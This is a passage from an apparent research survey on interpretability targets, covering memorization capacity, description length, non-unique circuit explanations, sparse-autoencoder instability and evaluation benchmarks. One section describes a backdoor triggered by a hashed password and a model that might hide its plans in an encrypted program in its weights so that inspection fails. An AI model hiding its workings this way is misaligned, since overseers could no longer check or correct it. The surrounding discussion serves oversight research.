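After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to send the strings to someone who has the model. They counted the bits saved, compared with sending the raw strings, as the amount the model had memorized. As the dataset grew, the saving rose and then leveled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25.1 million bits, enough for roughly 35,700 strings.

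Across models, capacity came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision didn't hold any additional data. Scaled up to a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 3.6 = 28.8 \text{ billion bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The file for such a model is about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter, so the stored information would be about a ninth of that. It would still fill about 6,000 books of 600,000 characters each.

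Morris and colleagues call their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the strings. Their random-string models also had at most about 20 million parameters. They cite earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on another family of transformers and found about 0.8, which would reduce the 3.6 gigabytes to 0.8.

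These experiments do prove that some networks have no short description. If a network has memorized 25 million random bits, then however it works inside, anyone with a million-bit description of it could use that to compress the random strings, and almost no random strings can be compressed.

Ordinary text contains patterns, but some facts in it are close to random. A birthday, for example, takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so a model that stores the birthdays of a million people needs at least 8.5 million bits, and no theory of how it stores them can shorten the list.

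A model can't memorize most of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store one bit for every 520 tokens. In their experiments on real text, models memorized individual examples until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn patterns that also helped on new text. Those patterns are the part of what a network learns that could have a short description.

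### Description length from the shape of the loss

Storage capacity is the most a network can hold, and a particular trained network may hold less. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) study how much a trained network does hold using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same behavior. The more settings work equally well, the less precisely Alice has to specify the one she means.

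Suppose a network has two parameters, and its loss exceeds the minimum by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$. Dividing the tolerance by four also divides the area by four, so locating the disc takes two more bits. If the excess loss is just $w_1^2$, the second parameter doesn't matter and the good settings form a strip. Dividing the tolerance by four only halves the strip's width, so locating the strip takes one more bit.

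In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, and specifying one takes about

$$\lambda \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits, plus smaller terms. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. An ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, but a neural network can have a much smaller value. Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a two-part code whose extra length, compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data, grows like $\lambda \log n$ for $n$ data points.

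They then estimated $\lambda$ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at different stages of training. At each stage, they rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, and recorded how many distinct values were still needed. Models became harder to compress as they learned more, and over a large range of training the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated $\lambda$ ($R^2 = 0.98$).

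The agreement is useful because nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large transformer, and the estimates depend on settings that researchers choose. However, the formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values. Over a narrow range, a straight line in one can look like a straight line in the other. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is also a large tolerance. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 0.23 was equivalent to losing almost 90% of the training compute.

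Vaintrob makes a more basic objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theory is exact only in the limit of large data, and getting close to that limit can take exponentially much data in the worst case. Any noise or modeling error in the loss usually removes perfect flatness, so in that limit the theory should give the same answer as for an ordinary model. The near-flatness that researchers measure appears before the limit, at coarser tolerances. In the strip example, suppose the excess loss is $w_1^2 + 0.0001\,w_2^2$, with both parameters between −1 and 1. In the limit, the low-loss region is disc-like again, so $\lambda$ is 1. But at a tolerance of 0.01, the second parameter still hardly matters. Vaintrob accepts the mathematics but would rather describe what researchers measure with quantities from physics, such as free energy and heat capacity.

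A network's description length depends on how much error the description is allowed. Even with a fixed tolerance, the length measures only how many bits the parameters need, and those bits could be as hard to interpret as the original file.

### Everything a model knows and one thing it does

Much of the disagreement about whether networks are too complex comes from confusing the length of a description of everything a network has learned with the length of a description of what it does on one input.

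A telephone directory with a million random numbers has no short description, but one sentence can explain how to look up a number in it. Explaining a particular lookup takes that sentence and one entry. Similarly, a model might hold gigabytes of facts but use very few of them to complete "The princess lost". VPD gives this kind of short description for a single token position, using about 205 of its 10,000 subcomponents.

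Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is strong against a short description of everything a model does, and the random-string experiments support it. The argument is much weaker against short descriptions of how a model produces a single answer. Hinton's remark has the same limitation, since an image classifier might have no simple rule that covers all pedestrians and still use only a small part of its network on any one picture.

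Short explanations of single answers still leave a problem for safety. Explaining a million answers doesn't show what the model will do on the next input unless the same few mechanisms keep recurring. If every unusual input uses its own mechanism, a guarantee about all inputs has to account for every mechanism, and the description this requires could be nearly as long as the model.

The description of a single input may also get longer as models grow. In inneratom-ai's count, larger models needed more neurons at each token. A better choice of parts might slow this growth.

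Researchers can prove that a short description exists by producing it. Proving that none exists is harder, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description in general. Researchers could do so for the networks trained on random strings only because they knew how much information the strings contained, which nobody knows for ordinary text. A fair test would be to plot how much of the model's training compute a description recovers against its length in bits, including anything a reader needs to know beforehand. If a description a small fraction of the model's size recovers most of the compute, and that fraction keeps shrinking for larger models, Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably wrong. If each further gain takes about as many bits as the last, up to nearly the full size of the network, they are probably right about the whole model.

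### A program hidden like a cipher

A short description could also exist but be practically impossible to find. For example, a network might behave well unless its input contains a secret 128-bit password. The network stores only a scrambled version of the password, made with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It scrambles part of every input the same way and compares the result with the stored value. The person who built the network can describe it in a few lines. Someone with only the weights might notice the comparison, but would have to try up to $2^{128}$ passwords to find the input that triggers the bad behavior.

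A stronger scheme could scramble the whole program so that a reader couldn't even tell that it contains a comparison. The Alignment Research Center worries about this case, which would defeat any method that studies only the finished weights, whatever its target.

Panickssery doubts that ordinary training would produce such a network, because training works by small improvements and a partly correct key usually doesn't improve a cipher's output. With 127 of a key's 128 bits right, the output is still garbage, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. She adds that if a deceptive AI did learn to hold an encrypted program, there would probably be an earlier stage of training when people could still interpret it.

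This is a good argument against ciphers arising by accident. It doesn't cover a person who deliberately hides a program in a model's weights, or a model capable enough to design a cipher and find a way to store its plans in it. The point about earlier stages helps only if someone keeps copies of the model from those stages and examines them in time. A network can also be hard to read without any cipher, because its mechanisms are numerous and irregular.

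Researchers could test Panickssery's claim by studying how a network's workings change over training, and checking whether behavior they could explain early on becomes harder to explain later even though the behavior itself is no more complicated. A clear case would be strong evidence against her claim, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence for it, since researchers would miss a well-hidden program.

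### The choice of language

Even if a short description exists and researchers can find it, there may be others. Morris and colleagues define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string relative to a chosen computational model, which amounts to a programming language. A standard theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

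$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c.$$

This is because anyone with a short program in language B can run it in language A by first writing an interpreter for B in A. The constant is the length of that interpreter, which doesn't depend on $x$.

Suppose the interpreter takes 100,000 bits. The choice of language then hardly matters for a description of a full model of 28.8 billion bits. But 100,000 bits is almost 400 times the length of the 264-bit rule for addition modulo 113, so for explanations short enough to read, the choice of language can determine which one is shortest.

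Which explanation is shortest depends on the language it is written in. Someone could add a one-letter command to Python that runs the trigonometric algorithm Nanda and colleagues found. The trigonometric explanation would then be shorter than `(a + b) % 113`, though the network would be unchanged. Every language has some commands built in, even if this one looks contrived, and a mathematician and a programmer may disagree in good faith about which ones are basic.

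Researchers can reduce the problem by agreeing on a language before they see the results. They also have to require mechanistic faithfulness, since both explanations give the right sums.

### Many circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

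One way to compute XOR from simpler steps is "a or b, but not both". Another is "a without b, or b without a". When both inputs are 1, the first method's intermediate steps ("a or b" and "both") give 1 and 1, while the second's ("a without b" and "b without a") give 0 and 0. The two methods always give the same answer, but they can't both correctly describe the network's intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

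One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if we count anything above 0.25 as "true", and "and" if we set the threshold at 0.75. The neuron itself doesn't determine which threshold we should use.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its steps. They used interchange interventions, running the network on one input, replacing some activations with those from another input, and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm's would. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

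As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't leave a single explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

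The problem is probably less severe for large models than these numbers suggest. A network with two binary inputs has only four input cases, so any yes-or-no reading of a neuron is one of 16 functions, and many readings will fit by chance. A language model has to behave consistently on far more inputs. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

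A stricter test would remove some of the candidates. Here, a circuit counted as perfect if it worked with the rest of the network removed. Six subcomponents passed the same test for "her", but the prediction collapsed when an adversary restored other parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for every part an explanation leaves out. That could eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but it wouldn't determine whether a neuron that takes three values means "or" or "and".

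They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations. The comparison holds if researchers can translate between the explanations, but not if one implies that editing a neuron will remove a behavior and another implies that it won't.

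### Dictionaries that differ between random seeds

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem at a much larger scale. A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries. For a dictionary with 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, just 30% were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders varied more across seeds than those trained with the older sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity.

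Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Two dictionaries could describe the activations in equally few bits yet differ in most of their entries.

A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes the disagreement look less serious. It estimated how likely each entry was to reappear with another seed. The stable entries contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

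Many unstable entries also turned out to be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a model represents something by a point on a circle, which takes two directions. One dictionary might use (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No entry in one closely matches an entry in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, neither pair is sparser, so the random seed determines which pair is learned. Gerasimov and colleagues showed in an artificial model that autoencoders can reliably find such a plane while learning different directions within it.

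The plane may therefore be the better unit here, which would make the explanation closer to unique but leave the reader with a larger part to interpret. This doesn't justify keeping every unstable entry. A feature that matters only in rare cases has little effect on average, so a test based on average effects could dismiss an entry that matters for safety.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The most extreme result about uniqueness concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. On this theory, a network implements an algorithm if the two can be mapped to each other so that changing a step of the algorithm and making the corresponding change to the network give the same output. A step may not have its own neurons, so researchers usually rotate the activations first and look for the step along the new axes.

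Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function and not just a rotation. They proved that a network that solves a task then fits every algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, as all finite texts do.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
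4. The network has enough layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because the mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Each layer contains enough information to identify the input, so the mapping can identify it, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that lead to the required output. Such a mapping is a kind of lookup table and provides no evidence about how the network works.

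Experiments showed that training can find such mappings. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of interventions, although they couldn't do the task at all.

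In another task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. When the mappings were rotations, the match to the proposed algorithms was much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network did the computation. This difference between layers disappeared with flexible mappings, which gave a nearly perfect match in every layer.

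Sutter and colleagues also found that these mappings generalized to new sentences with familiar names but did badly when trained on one set of names and tested on another. A mapping that captures a real mechanism should work on new names, since the model itself does. They suggest that generalization should be central to such tests.

This agrees with *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), which argues that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted mappings. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same problem decades ago, arguing that under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues want prediction and generalization to guide the choice of mappings. For the task with two pairs, a rotation was enough to find the expected algorithm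 in a trained network, which is a much stronger result than finding it with a mapping that could fit anything.

Restricting researchers to simple mappings doesn't fully solve the problem, because *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear mappings produce false connections. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were too limited for some tasks, while a more flexible linear mapping made such errors more likely. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each step takes place.

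Researchers could balance the two dangers by measuring description length, counting the bits needed for the mapping as well as the algorithm. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable numbers, while a mapping that does the whole task itself may need far more. On a random network, the mapping would have to contain the algorithm. An explanation would then score well only if the network itself did part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues mention a similar method from earlier research but don't think that research settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity. The result would also depend on the language used to count the bits.

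To find out whether the remaining explanations conflict, researchers could collect all the ones that pass the same tests and look for an intervention on which their predictions differ. Running that intervention would rule out at least one of them. If their predictions match on every intervention and every new input, and a simple translation turns one into another, they are the same explanation in different words. If their predictions match but no simple translation exists, the network has more than one good explanation, and researchers can choose whichever is easier to use.

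## How a target is tested

Researchers who have several working explanations of a network need a reason to prefer the shorter or the more modular one. Most tests don't provide one, because they measure how well a method reaches its target, not whether the target is worth reaching. The tests also differ from method to method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the field has no widely accepted standards. Researchers compare sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity, but circuit-finding methods on faithfulness, coverage or computing time.

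### Networks with a known circuit

The simplest way to check a circuit-finding method is to put a circuit into a network and see whether the method finds it. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into a transformer whose parts carry out the program's steps. But unlike in an ordinary network, most of the transformer's weights and activations are zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin et al., 2024) trains more realistic networks to contain the same circuits.

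Researchers assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP layer in a network. During training, they replaced a component's activations with those from another input, as in an interchange intervention, and penalized the network if its output didn't change as the program's did under the corresponding swap.

This isn't quite enough. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the part assigned to that computation does so. Two other parts both hold x, and the network adds one to the output and subtracts the other. On an input of 4, the output is 14 + 4 − 4 = 14, which is correct. But if the value in the first extra part is replaced with its value from an input of 10, the output becomes 14 + 10 − 4 = 20. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in the unassigned parts and penalized any change in the output.

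Five circuit-finding methods were compared on 16 of the 86 networks in the collection. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, based on circuits people had found by hand, did not show which of the two was better.

Some of the results may come from how the networks were made. One gradient-based method did badly, and the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the unusual training. The known circuits are also imperfect, because setting parts outside them to zero changes the output, although setting those parts to their average doesn't.

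The larger problem for choosing a target is that every network in the collection was trained to contain a short program with separate steps. A method that scores well can find such a program when there is one, but its score isn't evidence that ordinary networks contain such programs. The networks are also tiny and perform one task each, so Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds that these benchmarks only test whether a method can locate a circuit. It proposes a benchmark, built on InterpBench, to test explanations of what the circuit's parts do.

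### Accuracy against size

In ordinary language models nobody knows the true circuit, so researchers measure how much of the model's behavior a circuit preserves at a given size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark based on this measure. One of its tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

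Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a changed input that has a different right answer. It then computes

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is how strongly the output favors the original answer over the changed one. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. If these give 4, 5 and 1, then $f$ is 3/4.

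The benchmark computes two scores from the curve of $f$ against size. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues wanted both because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it.

A circuit can do well on one of these aims and badly on the other. If it leaves out the parts of the model that favor the wrong answer, its $f$ can be above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 from a competition built on the benchmark, while circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1. The circuits that scored 3.20 contain parts that help with the task, but they are a poor description of what the model does.

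Neither score depends much on the quality of small circuits, because both measure size on a linear scale from 0 to 1. Circuits with under 1% of the connections, the only ones a person might read in full, account for about 1% of the area. Replacing useless circuits at those sizes with perfect ones would improve the CMD by only about 0.01. Many of the leading methods differ by no more than that for GPT-2 on the task with names, where they scored 0.02 or 0.03. A logarithmic scale would be better for someone who cares about brevity.

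Comparing methods also requires a common unit of circuit size, because some circuits consist of whole parts, such as attention heads, and others consist of single connections. Mueller and colleagues count a part as all of its outgoing connections. If the part's output has d dimensions, they count each dimension as 1/d of those connections.

Suppose a network has 100 parts and 4,950 connections, and one part performs the whole task using only one of its 50 outgoing connections. The benchmark counts the circuit's size as 50 if a method selects the part and 1 if it selects the connection. But the part takes fewer bits to identify, about 7 compared with about 12 for the connection.

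This choice of unit probably explains a lot of the results. On GPT-2 and the task with names, the same basic method had a CMD of 0.38 when it selected parts and 0.03 when it selected connections. Mueller and colleagues think circuits made of parts did badly because each part adds so many connections. A reader might still find five attention heads easier to understand than 200 connections, which the benchmark doesn't test.

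The score can rank the worse of two circuits higher even when they are the same size and scored in the same units. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits by how often each gave the full model's answer on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated methods, a standard faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The error rate could be much higher when the excluded signals were set to zero, exceeding half of the pairs in one set of circuits for comparing years.

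Geng and colleagues partly blame the test. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. They restored some of the original signals in 100 cases of this error, and the ranking reversed in 96 of them.

Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Suppose that on each of ten prompts, the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%. One circuit gives "Mary" 55% every time. Another matches the model exactly on nine prompts and gives "Mary" 45% on the tenth. The first circuit agrees with the model's answer more often, but the second circuit's probabilities are much closer to the model's, and a researcher could reasonably prefer it. The check on new prompts also replaces signals from outside the circuit, so it doesn't show the mechanism directly.

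### Labels and random networks

Automated labeling tests whether a part has a short description, which is closer to what a reader wants. One language model writes a label for the part, and another uses the label to pick out texts that activate the part or to judge whether the words marked in those texts are the right ones.

In an intruder test, a reader is given no label and has to pick out the one example that doesn't belong to a part from several that do. This tests whether the examples that belong have something recognizable in common, regardless of how well anyone described it.

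A part that has nothing to do with what the network learned can pass either test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They labeled 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary. The labeling scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped for the largest model, but differed more clearly for smaller ones.

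A further control was to give the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared. Labeling scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks score well because they still turn each word into a fairly consistent pattern, so a dictionary can learn an entry for "dog" and a labeler can describe it correctly. The label is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned to do.

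Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by counting how many different words activate an entry. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random ones most still responded to only one or a few. They conclude that a high average labeling score isn't enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

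Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized the autoencoder. In their mildest version, each dictionary entry started in a random direction and had to stay close to it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated labeling, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. They also did about as well at finding concepts and changing single facts.

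A limit of 0.8 still leaves an entry plenty of room to learn. An entry of length 1 can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction at right angles to its starting point. That is large in this model's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and editing got clearly worse, but finding a concept with a single entry worked about as well as before. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

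### Dictionaries against simpler tools

Testing a dictionary on a practical task doesn't require knowing what the true features are. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether dictionary entries help detect harmful requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on all the activations at one point in the model. The probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen in training. A classifier that used only one dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples well. A classifier that used about 20 entries could, but it did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

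AxBench, another 2025 benchmark, tested whether methods could detect a concept in text and steer a model's writing toward it, using 500 concepts and two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. Simple methods based on labeled examples were best at detection, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either. A later paper disputes the steering result and reports that autoencoders can beat the simple methods.

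Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether researchers could locate a single variable. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might keep track of the position of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is the second option in question A and the fourth in question B. Copying the variable from B into A should make the model choose A's fourth option. The table gives the percentage of trials in which copying had the expected result, averaged over layers, with the best layer's percentage in parentheses.

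| What researchers swap | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from examples of the variable | 77 (93) | 77 (91) |
| Single dimensions of the residual stream | 63 (84) | 66 (73) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 51 (65) | 58 (65) |
| All the activations at once | 44 (77) | 46 (68) |

The dictionary entries did worse than the raw dimensions they were supposed to improve on. For another variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, every method scored at chance on Gemma. Either all the methods failed or the model doesn't carry a 1, and the test can't show which.

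These results are strong evidence against relying on current dictionaries for concepts that researchers can already name and collect examples of. They are weaker evidence against sparsity as a target, because the methods that did better learn from examples of a concept named in advance, while a dictionary's main use is to find concepts nobody had thought of. Current dictionaries may also have done poorly because they implement sparsity badly. To test sparsity itself, researchers would have to vary how sparse a description is while keeping the rest of the method the same.

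The available scores may be too noisy for that. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for autoencoders. One of them trains a classifier with a deliberate bias, such as treating all doctors as male, then removes the dictionary entries linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At one setting, this score fell as the autoencoder trained, so choosing dictionaries by it would favor those with less training.

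Chanin also trained four similar designs from three random seeds each. On many measures, a different design scored best for each seed. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished differences between the designs from noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three tests whether single entries match concepts. It uses 113 datasets, and the older version of the test uses five.

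### Whether smaller and sparser networks are easier to read

A more direct test of a target is to change how compact or sparse a network is and see whether people understand it better. Jonathan Frankle and David Bau ran an early version of this test in 2019. They removed more and more weights from an image classifier and counted the units that matched a recognizable visual concept. The count stayed about the same until over 90% of the weights were gone, and accuracy began to fall at that point too.

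The study tested whether pruning harms interpretability and found that it mostly didn't. Pruning didn't increase the number of readable units either, even in a network with only a tenth of the original weights. But this count didn't measure how easily a person could trace the connections between units, which is where removing weights should help most.

Studies with human readers have had mixed results. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues used intruder tests on topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics, each a list of related words. Models that predicted new documents better sometimes had topics that made less sense to people. Better prediction means a shorter code for the new documents, so this is fairly direct evidence that compressing data better doesn't always make the parts more readable. However, that code length doesn't include the length of the model itself, which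 a full description length would.

In a 2017 experiment, Anant Subramanian and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn word vectors into sparse ones. Readers saw a group of words that scored high on one dimension, plus one word that didn't, and picked out the odd word far more often with the sparse vectors than with the originals. This supports sparsity as a way to get parts people can name, but it doesn't show that naming the parts helps anyone understand a computation.

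Making a network smaller may not by itself make it easier to interpret. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine image models, neither model size nor the amount of training data consistently affected how well people did.

The studies of weight-sparse transformers measured circuit size and, later, whether a language model could describe single weights. They didn't compare what people could predict when given a sparse model and a dense model of equal ability. Golechha and colleagues didn't run such a comparison for modular networks either.

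### How a score can rise without understanding

When the true features are known, researchers can see where a score diverges from what it is meant to measure. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 entries and 20 active at a time. These settings matched the data exactly, which never happens with a real language model.

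In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, which normally looks decent. But three of them found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth found 43%.

This is possible because the features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one in 300,000 to one in 16. The most common 8% of features therefore account for roughly 55% of all feature occurrences. A dictionary that represents those features well explains much of the variance, and it can approximate some of the rest with entries that don't match any true feature.

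The rarest 1,600 features, half of the total, account for less than 1% of appearances. Finding all of them would raise the autoencoder's score by less than one percentage point, while a small improvement on the common features would raise it more. A team that keeps the highest-scoring design will therefore tend to choose designs that describe common features more precisely, even though the feature that matters for safety may be rare.

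A description length that counts only average errors has the same weakness, which can mislead even careful researchers. The score was a sensible guide when dictionaries were bad at everything, but it became misleading as researchers selected for it.

Artificial data can reveal the problem but can't show how bad it is in real models. The features in this experiment were independent, unlike those in language. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlations and hierarchies, and also found that good reconstruction didn't guarantee good dictionary entries. They treat their benchmark as a minimum standard. An autoencoder that fails when features really are directions, as its design assumes, has little chance of working on a language model, where features may not be directions.

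### What a decisive test would look like

A test of the target would have to measure what an explanation lets a reader do that they couldn't do otherwise. Prediction is probably the best measure. Researchers would choose a model and several of its behaviors, and teams with different targets would explain those behaviors. One team might aim for an explanation that takes the fewest bits, another for separable modules, and a third might describe the neurons as they are. Readers would then use each explanation to predict the model's answers to new inputs and the effects of specific edits to its weights or activations.

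The readers would have to record their predictions before anyone ran the model. This would test fruitfulness, one of the virtues Ayonrinde and Jaburi list. An explanation deserves more credit if it leads people to look for cases that could refute it. Gao and colleagues came close when they used their bracket circuit to find long lists that the full model would get wrong, but they tested one kind of explanation on one model.

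Ordinary inputs would make the test too easy. Nearly anyone would guess that "The princess lost" continues with "her", whatever explanation they had read. The organizers should choose inputs for which people without an explanation predict the model's output badly. They should also include rare inputs, as well as edits that the explanation implies will have no effect. One group of readers should see only examples of the model's past behavior. Another should get an explanation of a randomized network in the same format, to check whether a confident-looking description improves the score by itself.

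The organizers would have to give readers the same amount of time for each explanation and decide how to measure length before seeing any results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits it takes to state, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Counting things is especially unreliable, because a simple object and a very complicated one both count as one.

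Comparing teams would still confuse the effect of the target with the skill of the people pursuing it. Researchers could reduce this problem by varying the target within one method. For example, they could describe the same behavior twice, using different values of $\alpha$ (the weight on each piece in VPD's grouping step). The two descriptions would come from the same subcomponents but differ in length and in how they divide the network. For modularity, they could train several networks with different penalties on connections between clusters and compare those that perform equally well.

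The test would have to be fairly large. If readers get 75% of predictions right with one explanation and 80% with another, a test with 200 predictions for each explanation could easily miss the difference. It would need about 1,100 independent predictions for each to have a good chance of detecting it. AI agents could make many of these predictions with little effort, but they might predict just as well from a long explanation as from a short one, so people and agents would need to be tested separately.
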